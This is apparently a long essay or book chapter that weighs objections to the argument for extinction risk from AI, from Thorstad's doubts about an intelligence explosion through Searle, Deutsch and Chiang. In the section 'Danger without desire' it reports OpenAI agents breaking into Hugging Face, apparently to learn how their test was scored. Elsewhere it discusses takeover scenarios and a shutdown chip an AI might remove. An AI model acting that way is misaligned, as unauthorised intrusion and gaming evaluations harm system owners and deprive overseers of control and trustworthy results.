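David Thorstad makes the best academic version of the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, and attacks only the growth that advocates expect after that. Many of them imagine a machine that exceeds us by several orders of magnitude, or by as much as we exceed mice. Exponential growth may be too slow for this, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

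Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he sees several reasons to doubt it. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who also expect diminishing returns.

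He also warns against extrapolating a period of rapid growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

The history of Moore's law can also support the other side. Ideas did get harder to find, but progress continued for four decades because the number of researchers grew. If AI systems can do research, better AI also means more researchers, which is the feedback that advocates have in mind. Drug research had no such feedback, since drugs cannot do research. Whether the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty depends on the size of each effect, which Thorstad's examples alone cannot settle.

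### Current estimates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to answer this question for an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, AI can help research by learning to do more kinds of research task and by doing them with less computing power. Progress on tasks AI can already do will not sustain an explosion if people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Learning new tasks alone is not enough either, because it spreads the same chips over more work.

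Tadepalli therefore calculates a return for each. For efficiency, he estimates that the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing has been growing at a rate of 0.92 a year, and research staff at a rate of 0.86. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. An explosion requires slightly more than 2. He estimates the other return, on learning new tasks, at 3.45, well above 1.

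In this model, φ ends up above 1 exactly when both returns are above 1, though the returns are not themselves values of φ. The central estimates therefore narrowly favour an explosion. But the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the range for new tasks also extends below 1. When Tadepalli simulated the model with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, 49 per cent produced an explosion. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion.

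Earlier studies of efficiency are no more decisive. Their central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and one study gives only a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli's model also leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, which could make an explosion harder, and the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make it easier. Confident claims in either direction go well beyond this evidence. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that an explosion will happen, but his starting presumption that it is very unlikely is hard to maintain when the best available estimates fall almost exactly on the threshold.

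### Limits that are not close to human ability

Even if φ is low, slow growth could eventually make premise 1 true. Thorstad's argument concerns a machine that is to us as we are to mice, but premise 4 requires much less, since human groups have conquered others of equal intelligence. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Speed still matters, because decades between major advances would give engineers the time Pinker expects them to have.

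The limits on prediction apply to people as well as machines. Ord agrees with Pinker that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, would sometimes face hopeless prediction problems, and could still lose a sufficiently unfair game. But an AI in conflict with people would only have to predict and plan better than they do. A perfect mind might have only a modest advantage in chaotic systems such as the weather, which supports the critics' objection. This kind of limit offers much less protection against computer break-ins, where the target is a fixed piece of software that an attacker can copy and study.

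An absolute ceiling on intelligence would be a stronger objection, but only if it were just above the human level. Ord lists several candidates, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks and the energy available from one star. None of these is connected to the human brain, so it would be a coincidence if one stopped machines just above our level. Training data is the most plausible exception, because language models learn mainly from what people have written. Developers can get around this by rewarding a model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks performance might level off where answers are harder to check. A sceptic could therefore reasonably expect machines to be superhuman in mathematics but fairly ordinary in politics.

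### The evidence of 2026

The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers examined performance data, computing power, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year.

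The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's central figure is double the previous pace, but the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot easily check the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic has also sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals.

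This counts against the claim in the title of Chiang's essay, at least if we allow the computers some human help. It does not show that φ is above 1. A useful new tool could double the pace of research once and then have no further effect, and the figures for a single year would look much the same. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the study, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that it will compound, and the people who expected an infinite population by 2026 were also extrapolating an accelerating trend. Ord's mathematics supports this caution, since returns over a limited period cannot show whether growth will end in an explosion. However, Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI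 in 2027* (2026) that METR also did not see the strong diminishing returns that the critics had led us to expect.

An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated the world's best mathematicians since 1859, and other people have now independently verified it. The Navier–Stokes proof also passed a computer check. Any ceiling on AI's ability in mathematics is therefore no lower than what people could achieve alone. But mathematicians don't need factories, patients or particle colliders, and a computer can check a proof without waiting for the results of a physical experiment. Pinker and Naam could accept all these results without changing their minds about fields that depend on experiments.

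## The objection that machines neither understand nor feel

John Searle based his objection on machines' lack of a mind, rather than on the limits to their abilities described in the previous section. He thought a computer could fly aeroplanes and win at chess without understanding or wanting anything, and he concluded that it could never set out to destroy us. Many other sceptics also deny that machines understand, but few draw the same conclusion.

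### Searle's argument

In 1980 Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rule book to match their shapes to the characters he should pass back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are writing to a native speaker, though the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their form (syntax) and has no access to their meaning (semantics). The usual reply to this "Chinese room" argument is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Philosophers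 have argued about this for more than forty years.

Searle's 2014 review of Bostrom and the philosopher Luciano Floridi added a distinction between facts that hold whatever anyone thinks and facts that depend on an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* explains it with a machine that receives 2 and 2 and puts out 4. For Searle, the output means nothing until a person interprets it, so the machine has not added on its own. According to the quotations in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), he similarly held that Garry Kasparov could play chess only because Kasparov was conscious of playing and, for example, of the knight that threatened his queen. The computer Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess, let alone beat Kasparov.

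Applied to AI risk, the argument runs as follows:

1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Manipulating symbols does not by itself produce understanding, desire or any other conscious state.
3. Without consciousness, a machine has no real motives.
4. A superintelligent computer therefore cannot be motivated to kill us.

Searle granted that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle held that computers, like our other tools, endanger us only through misuse.

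Searle's argument offers reassurance only about digital computers, although these are what AI companies use. He thought consciousness was a biological process in the brain, and he discussed building an artificial brain that does what real ones do. In a passage Hibbard quotes, he advised anyone attempting this to get the inner processes right, since the behaviour would then follow. On his view, such a machine would have real desires, some of which could be murderous.

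### Danger without desire

Searle's conclusion does not follow from his theory of mind alone. He agreed that only behaviour matters when a computer drives a car, but said that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, "the malicious motivation should be real". But Bostrom had not predicted malice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, points out that his book takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A footnote adds that a machine could have "true intentionality" (mental states that are really about something), but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle does not mention either passage.

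The core argument for existential risk requires AI systems to have goals only in a behavioural sense. A system has such a goal if it chooses actions for their expected results and chooses different ones when something gets in the way. A chess program, for example, can win without wanting to, because it plays the move it estimates is most likely to win and calculates again if the opponent finds a good reply. In a reply to critics that MIRI quotes, Russell wrote that he was worried about machines that are very good at choosing actions, whether or not they develop any "spooky emergent consciousness".

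In the most thorough reply, *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants Searle's Chinese room argument. He borrows the prefix "z-" from the philosophical literature on zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experience. A computer without desires can still have "z-desires", structures that make it behave as though it had desires. For example, a chess program that tunes its own judgement by playing many fast games against versions of itself may come to rate positions highly when both its rooks stand on the c-file. It will then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. The program has formed this z-desire in pursuit of its z-desire to win. Häggström sees no reason why a superintelligence could not form a z-desire to remove humanity in the same way. His example is enough to answer Searle because it shows that a program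 can acquire subgoals nobody gave it, but the claim that a program will acquire dangerous ones still depends on premises 2 and 3.

Suppose that the slips of paper leaving the Chinese room go to a bank, which treats them as payment orders. The man in the room still understands no Chinese. If the rules lead him to empty somebody's account, his ignorance does not protect the owner, and it prevents him, the only conscious being in the room, from noticing the theft.

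Searle could answer that the goals in all these examples belong to people. Programmers wanted a program that wins at chess, and we speak loosely when we say the program wants to win. Attributing the goals to people is reasonable while a machine does what its owners want, but awkward when it does something else. In 2012 defective trading software at Knight Capital, an American financial firm, made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the company 440 million dollars. Nobody had the goal of making those trades. Searle would presumably have called this a malfunction, which seems right for software that was not working towards anything.

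The word fits less well when a system departs from its instructions by planning. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took coordinated steps, apparently to learn how their test was scored, without any user asking them to. An investigator trying to predict their next step would have done better to ask what the agents were looking for than what OpenAI wanted. Searle could insist that "looking for" is only a figure of speech. That might matter for deciding whom to blame, but defenders need whichever description predicts the behaviour. If every real goal belongs to a person, premise 2 becomes the claim that machines may act on patterns that match nobody's goals, and Searle's theory doesn't rule that out.

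A stronger argument from consciousness against the case for AI risk would be that only conscious beings can plan well enough to take control. MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness does for us. This would be an objection to premise 1, but Searle could not easily have made it because, as Häggström notes, he had accepted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

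"Consciousness" has two meanings, which is part of the difficulty. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, distinguishes them using the philosopher Ned Block's terms. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone, while access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. A good planner plausibly needs something like access consciousness, since it has to combine what it knows about many things. But access consciousness is a matter of how information flows, and a machine can have it without feeling anything. The AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 either lacked phenomenal consciousness or had it, and both possibilities count against the claim that machines are incompetent because they lack it.

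### Penrose, Chomsky, Floridi and Kaku

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that computers can match everything people do. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement, G, that the rules cannot prove. Suppose that some set of rules, F, captures everything mathematicians can establish. Mathematicians who accept F as sound can see that its G is true, so they can establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concludes that no computation captures mathematical understanding, and he suspects that this understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain.

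Most logicians reject the inference. It works only if the mathematicians know that F is sound, but an F that described a human brain would be enormously complicated and probably full of mistakes. Without that knowledge, they can say only that G is true if F is consistent, and a computer following F can prove this too.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Penrose, because his argument never implied that computers cannot find proofs within a formal system. It does suggest that the range of abilities he reserves for human beings is small. A machine doesn't have to recognise the truth of its own G to break into a power station or design a virus. Penrose was arguing about the nature of the mind, and his conclusion has little bearing on extinction even if it is correct.

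Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued in "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a New York Times essay of March 2023, that language models describe and predict but do not explain. A person can report that an apple fell, or predict that it will fall if a hand opens. An explanation, such as a theory of gravity, also covers what would happen in other cases and why. They regarded this ability to say what could and could not be the case as the mark of real intelligence. They also argued that ChatGPT, after being trained to avoid offensive opinions, could not take a moral stand of its own.

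The essay warns that existing chatbots will spoil science and ethics by spreading a mistaken idea of language and knowledge. It does not argue that AI cannot cause extinction. That conclusion would not follow easily either, since Chomsky allowed in an interview two months later that machines might surpass people in performance. Part of the criticism now seems weaker, because a system that finds new mathematical proofs can show what could not be the case, at least in mathematics. But Chomsky may still be right that language models teach us nothing about how children acquire language.

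Floridi disagreed with Searle's review of his book but shares much of Searle's view of machines. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that digital systems cannot think or know. He described smart technologies as ordinary artefacts that outperform us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He argued that they succeed largely because people have adapted the world to suit them. In "Should we be afraid of AI?", a 2016 essay in the magazine Aeon that addresses the fear of superintelligence, he calls true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody knows how to begin building it. He thinks we should worry about how people use the technology they have. He is equally scornful of people who await the singularity and people who devote themselves to proving that computers can't think.

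In his toaster remark, Floridi concedes the main reply to Searle, which is that a machine's lack of understanding doesn't make us safe if it can outperform us without understanding. He bases his reassurance instead on the adapted environment. This is a better argument because it gives a reason to expect machines to fail in places that people have not prepared for them. But banks, laboratories, power grids and armies have moved much of their work onto computers since 2014, so by Floridi's own reasoning, systems with no understanding can now achieve more than they could then.

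The physicist Michio Kaku gave a simpler version of the objection on CNN in August 2023. He called chatbots "glorified tape recorders" that splice together pieces of human writing from the web and cannot tell truth from falsehood. The comparison was poor even then, since a tape recorder cannot answer a question that nobody has asked before. It also concerned only the chatbots of the time, and Kaku does not dismiss the long-term danger. He has often suggested that once robots become as clever as monkeys, we should fit them with a chip that switches them off if they have murderous thoughts. The proposal assumes that people could recognise such thoughts and that the robot could not remove the chip, so it takes for granted much of what premise 2 puts in doubt.

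Ted Chiang has made a similar point about present systems with a better argument. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) reports his observation that a language model will write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan on request, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious conquerors. If the characters are instead a helpful chatbot and a user, and a person types the user's lines, the chatbot is just as fictional as Caesar. This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's reports of its feelings at face value. But it is less reassuring once developers connect the model to other software, because a program can then carry out the fictional assistant's command to transfer real money.

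These critics therefore make quite different claims about extinction:

| Critic | What machines lack | Position on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Understanding, desires and motives | Computers cannot set out to destroy us; people could use them to do so |
| Floridi | Thought and knowledge | The feared kind of AI is implausible; misuse is the real problem |
| Penrose | Understanding that goes beyond computation | Does not follow from the argument either way |
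| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull | Explanation and moral judgement | Not a subject of the essay |
| Kaku | Originality and a sense of what is true | A future danger that safeguards could handle |
| Chiang | Consciousness | Not part of this argument |

### Deutsch's slave revolt

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, holds almost the opposite view from Searle, because he expects the main danger to come from machines that really understand. Walker brought him together with Pinker in late 2023 for the podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

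Deutsch argued from computational universality, the principle that a universal computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that any physical object can. A brain is a physical object, so a computer can simulate it, including its hormones. There must therefore be some program that thinks as a person does. Deutsch believes it would also be conscious, because he sees nothing in our heads except computation. Pinker answered that a simulation might behave like a person with "no one home", and that nobody may ever be able to tell. Deutsch called this dualism, the belief that the mind is something beyond the physical world. Pinker denied it, saying that experience might depend on the physical material of the brain without requiring a soul.

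Searle had made a similar objection in 1980, remarking that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A simulated calculation, however, gives a real answer. If consciousness is like rain, Searle and Pinker have a point against Deutsch. But planning is surely more like calculation, and a simulated planner's plan works as well as any other.

Deutsch concludes from his theory that artificial general intelligences would be people with rights, and that making them work for us would be slavery. He said the most plausible AI catastrophe is a slave revolt. Pinker asked why a machine should mind being a slave. He argued that goals are independent of intelligence, so a machine could look for a new cure or melody without craving freedom. Deutsch replied that a creative system "can't be obedient". His example was that nobody looking for a new source of electricity in 1900 could have known that the answer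 lay in the uranium atom, so a machine incapable of thinking about uranium would never have found nuclear power. Pinker accepted that this was a reason not to limit a machine's knowledge, but asked why it was also a reason not to limit its goals. Deutsch answered that an inventor needs values to choose between lines of research, and that fixed values will sooner or later lead to a dead end.

The uranium example supports Deutsch's claim about knowledge much better than his claim about values. An inventor who gives up on steam engines to study atoms has changed methods but still aims to produce electricity. People sometimes discover new aims through their work, but Deutsch needs to show that nobody can be creative without doing so.

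The AI systems of 2026 also present Deutsch with a dilemma. They have found original proofs while mostly doing what people asked. If that counts as creativity, a system can be both creative and largely obedient. Deutsch could say it doesn't, as he said of ChatGPT in 2023, when he pointed out that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. But then machines can become extremely capable without being creative in his sense, and he can no longer assume that the serious dangers will come only from artificial people. In the podcast he saw no sign that general intelligence was near. He compared researchers working on its safety to researchers working on starship safety, and considered the safety of ordinary AI a matter of setting standards, as with driverless cars.

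Deutsch would prevent the revolt by admitting artificial people to society and educating them well. He noted that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to civilisation. That would be about 80 people in a world of eight billion, and the rest of us can usually contain them because they have ordinary human abilities. We could not count on containing even one hostile superintelligence, particularly if it could copy itself. Deutsch's view is close to premise 2, since he thinks nobody can guarantee that a true general intelligence will share our goals, but he trusts upbringing more than most safety advocates trust training.

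### Sceptics who believe in thinking machines

Pinker cannot use Searle's argument, because he regards thinking as computation. In his 2015 answer to Edge, he described beliefs, crudely, as a kind of information, whereas Searle held that information in a computer exists only in relation to conscious minds. They therefore dismissed the same danger for incompatible reasons. Searle held that a computer can have no goals, while Pinker held that it can have whatever goals its designers choose. Dennett also thought that a machine could have a mind, but he signed the statement on extinction, so people's beliefs about machine minds are evidently a poor guide to their beliefs about AI risk.

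Pinker does leave open whether machines could have experiences. He wrote in 2015 that the computational theory had never explained first-person subjectivity. He would take seriously the idea that any sufficiently complicated control system has subjective experiences if an intelligent robot that monitored itself asked, unprompted, why it had them. Language models have since made this test hard to apply, because they learn from human writing in which people ask that question. A model might therefore repeat it without having any experiences.

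Consciousness is one of the five topics in the subtitle of Pinker's November 2026 essay. In Robbins's satirical summary, Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside an AI model, a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with the concept of pain, and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Robbins's fictional Ayn Rand replies that the vector merely records words, and that as a novelist she has killed many people without getting blood on her hands. This objection has force because a model that has read millions of descriptions of pain needs some internal way to represent the concept, whether or not it feels any. Finding such a pattern is therefore weak evidence of suffering, though it is not evidence against it.

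This dispute is mainly about what we owe to machines, and it barely affects the core argument. It could affect premise 4, because people who believe a system suffers may hesitate to switch it off, even if the belief is false. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) says consciousness is probably a property of life rather than computation, and warns against building AI that merely seems conscious.

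Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), had always thought that a machine could in principle have a mind, but he expected it to take a very long time and was unimpressed by the systems he saw. In 2022 he reported in The Economist that GPT-3 had given a time for the world record for walking across the English Channel. A year later, in an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said some of his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He felt that humanity was about to be "left in the dust", and he feared that AI might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

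He had believed that thinking required loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. He was astonished that networks which pass signals in one direction to produce each word could do so much. He still criticized the results, complaining in The Atlantic that July that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was nothing like his own work. He offered no new argument about goals or control, so his change of mind is chiefly evidence about premise 1. It carries some weight because his own theory of thinking had led him to expect much less.

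## The objection that superintelligence is capitalism's picture of itself

Searle's and Pinker's arguments concern what machines are and can do. Ted Chiang has also asked why so many people who run technology companies fear them. He thinks these people imagine that future machines will behave the way their own industry does.

### Chiang's strawberry picker

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News, begins with an example Elon Musk gave to Vanity Fair. An AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Musk's example is a variation on the paper-clip machine that Pinker considers preposterous. Chiang observes that most people find it absurd too, and asks why a surprising number of technologists do not.

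He answers that they already work for something similar. A technology start-up hopes to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, with little thought for the damage it causes. One of Chiang's examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

The strawberry picker also lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human and yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that companies behave this way. He admits that the people who run companies are presumably capable of insight. But they are not rewarded for using it, and they learn to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market rewards.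 Companies and the machine also both lack outside control, since governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated and people who tell doom stories assume that nobody could switch the machine off.

Chiang concludes that Silicon Valley has unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He also held that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, according to *Story of Your Strife* (2021), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter.

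Other writers took the comparison more literally. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross treated companies as "slow AIs", described Tesla as a battery maximiser, and used the history of companies to forecast what AI will do. Cory Doctorow, who summarised the talk in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), thinks billionaires who dread runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally run.

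Some AI researchers had nicknamed language models after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In The Economist in June 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi replied that people have lived among such monsters for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal systems that nobody fully understands. A month earlier, the writer Naomi Klein had argued in The Guardian that the richest companies in history were taking the digital record of human knowledge and locking it inside products they own.

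Readers often run together three claims in this literature:

- The origin claim is that fear of superintelligence comes from the fearful person's experience of capitalism.
- The rival-danger claim is that companies are the real danger, or at least the more urgent one.
- The motive claim is that AI companies spread the fear because they gain from it.

Chiang traced the fear of superintelligence to capitalism and saw capitalism as the danger to worry about instead, but he rejected the idea that technology giants were stoking the fear to distract people from how they used personal data. If they were, he reasoned, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the doomsayers' fears were "probably genuine".

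### Whether the origin of a fear matters

Even if Chiang is right about where the fear comes from, that would not make any of the four premises false, because people can reach true beliefs for poor reasons. Alexander (2018) made this reply in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a month after Chiang's essay appeared. He pointed out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build a fusion plant. Similarly, Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, but Hollywood's record of sexual harassment has no bearing on whether global warming is real.

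As a psychiatrist, Alexander is also wary of diagnosing projection. If a woman says that her husband hates their children, a therapist can always suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, and may later learn that the husband was abusing them. Alexander also disputes the history, noting that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that Hawking and David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

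The claim about where the fear comes from has some use. If Musk's life in business would have given him this fear whether or not the danger was real, then his alarm is not much evidence of danger. But a critic who discounts his alarm still has to answer the argument for the danger.

Several of Alexander's readers complained that he had not answered Chiang's claims about the machines themselves. Chiang writes that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems too abstract for people to follow. This is an objection to premise 3, on the usefulness of resources and continued operation, but the examples are weak. The mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers, just as Bostrom's machine could calculate more digits of pi. The genie would have to share people's goals, and under premise 2, the alignment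 premise, nobody can guarantee that. Even if one laboratory built a harmless system, another could still build a dangerous one.

Chiang's remarks about insight can be answered in the same way as Pinker's, because a system can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it. Chiang's account of companies shows how this can happen. Alexander notes that Facebook consists of people who know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Pinker called stories about clever machines with this defect self-refuting, but Chiang sees the same defect in existing businesses.

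### Companies as a precedent

The claim that companies are the danger to worry about counts against the core argument only if companies and superintelligence can't both be dangerous. Chiang worried about companies because they already existed and superintelligence did not. That was a sensible way to set priorities in 2017, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous once someone built it.

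Taken seriously, the comparison supports the core argument. People create companies, write down their purposes and have the legal power to dissolve them, yet companies sometimes gain control of the officials who are supposed to restrain them, which is known as regulatory capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Premise 4, that AI systems could prevail against human resistance, looks less far-fetched if an organisation of ordinary people can capture its overseers.

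Some people who blame companies draw nearly that conclusion. The journalist David Sirota (2026) wrote that the real existential risk is corruption, because politicians whom the industry has bought will fail to keep AI under control. This assumes that AI could get out of control. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Akash's 2023 post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, called AI companies that neglect the danger "the real X risks" (existential risks). He was urging people who already believed the core argument to treat the companies as adversaries. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who sues AI companies over copyright, is closer to Chiang. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls science-fiction scenarios of rogue machines a vessel for fear, but he still thinks a failure of alignment could cause a catastrophe.

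A sceptic can draw a stronger argument from the same history. Large companies have existed for about four centuries and have done enormous harm, but humanity has survived them. Rivals bankrupt them, courts break them up and governments tax them. If a superintelligence were just another company, we could expect harm on a similar scale. So the comparison is reassuring only if AI systems share the features that have kept companies in check.

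| | Company | Superintelligent AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Needs people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign | Might need few people or none |
| Speed | Takes days or months over large decisions | Could take seconds |
| Copying | Cannot duplicate its best employees | Can run as many copies as the available chips allow |
| Ability | On a hard problem, rarely much better than its best people | Much better than the best people, by definition |
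| Survival of people | Needs living customers | Depends on its goal |
| Legal standing | Can own property, sign contracts and sue | Has no such rights at present |

The most important difference between a corporation and a superintelligent AI is probably that the corporation needs staff. A company that planned a massacre would have to find employees willing to carry it out and keep it secret. Chiang conceded that corporations do not operate autonomously. Adding staff also increases a company's output more than its ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a game of chess over the internet, although they voted on each move and had advice from strong young players. Large groups also have trouble coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. Copies of an AI model would have to coordinate too, but they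 would start with the same knowledge and training.

Legal standing favours companies, which suggests that the dangers from companies and from AI could combine. A company that replaces most of its employees with AI systems keeps its property and its lawyers but loses the people who might have refused an order. Such a company, which Stross would call a slow AI, could then act much faster. Chiang and the safety advocates both have reason to fear this, and replacing employees in this way resembles the gradual route to loss of control in the Singapore Consensus.

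### The charges of hype, distraction and capture

The motive claim became more plausible after 2017, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now warn about products they sell. One of its three main versions, the hype version, is that companies want customers to infer that an AI clever enough to kill everyone is clever enough for their business. Another, the distraction version, is that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of the harm AI does today. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) records complaints from AI ethics researchers that such talk diverts attention and money and even helps the companies recruit.

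The regulatory capture version of this objection is the most popular in Washington. If a safety rule costs every developer 50 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 10 billion loses 0.5 per cent of it, while a rival with revenue of 100 million loses 50 per cent, so the larger company might welcome the rule. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the panic a political ploy in September 2026 and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants strict rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

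Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of debate by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best. He allows that these men now seem to believe the myth themselves, so his criticism doesn't depend on anyone lying. He is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on politics or extinction. But he goes too far in attributing the story to the industry, since his own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom and Hawking, who didn't work in it.

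A company's self-interested warning adds little evidence of danger, but it does not count against the danger or make other people's warnings less valuable. Suppose you give the core argument a 10 per cent chance of being right, and a company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the argument were right and 80 per cent of the time if it were wrong. The company's warning should raise your estimate only to about 11 per cent. Suppose also that an independent expert would warn 60 per cent of the time if the argument were right and 20 per cent of the time if it were wrong. The expert's warning alone should raise your estimate from 10 to 25 per cent.

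### Alexander's evidence against a corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander calls all three stories clearly false. He argues that independent experts are concerned, that the leaders themselves gave early warnings, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Besides the survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues, Alexander lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him two million dollars in shares. Alexander describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, which has been true only since he left Google in 2023. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the pioneers of deep learning, runs an AI company worth three billion dollars. This is strong evidence against the idea that people are concerned only when they can profit from it. It is weaker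 evidence against Ball, who could say that academics absorbed the industry's story too. Resigning at a financial loss is also good evidence that people are sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right.

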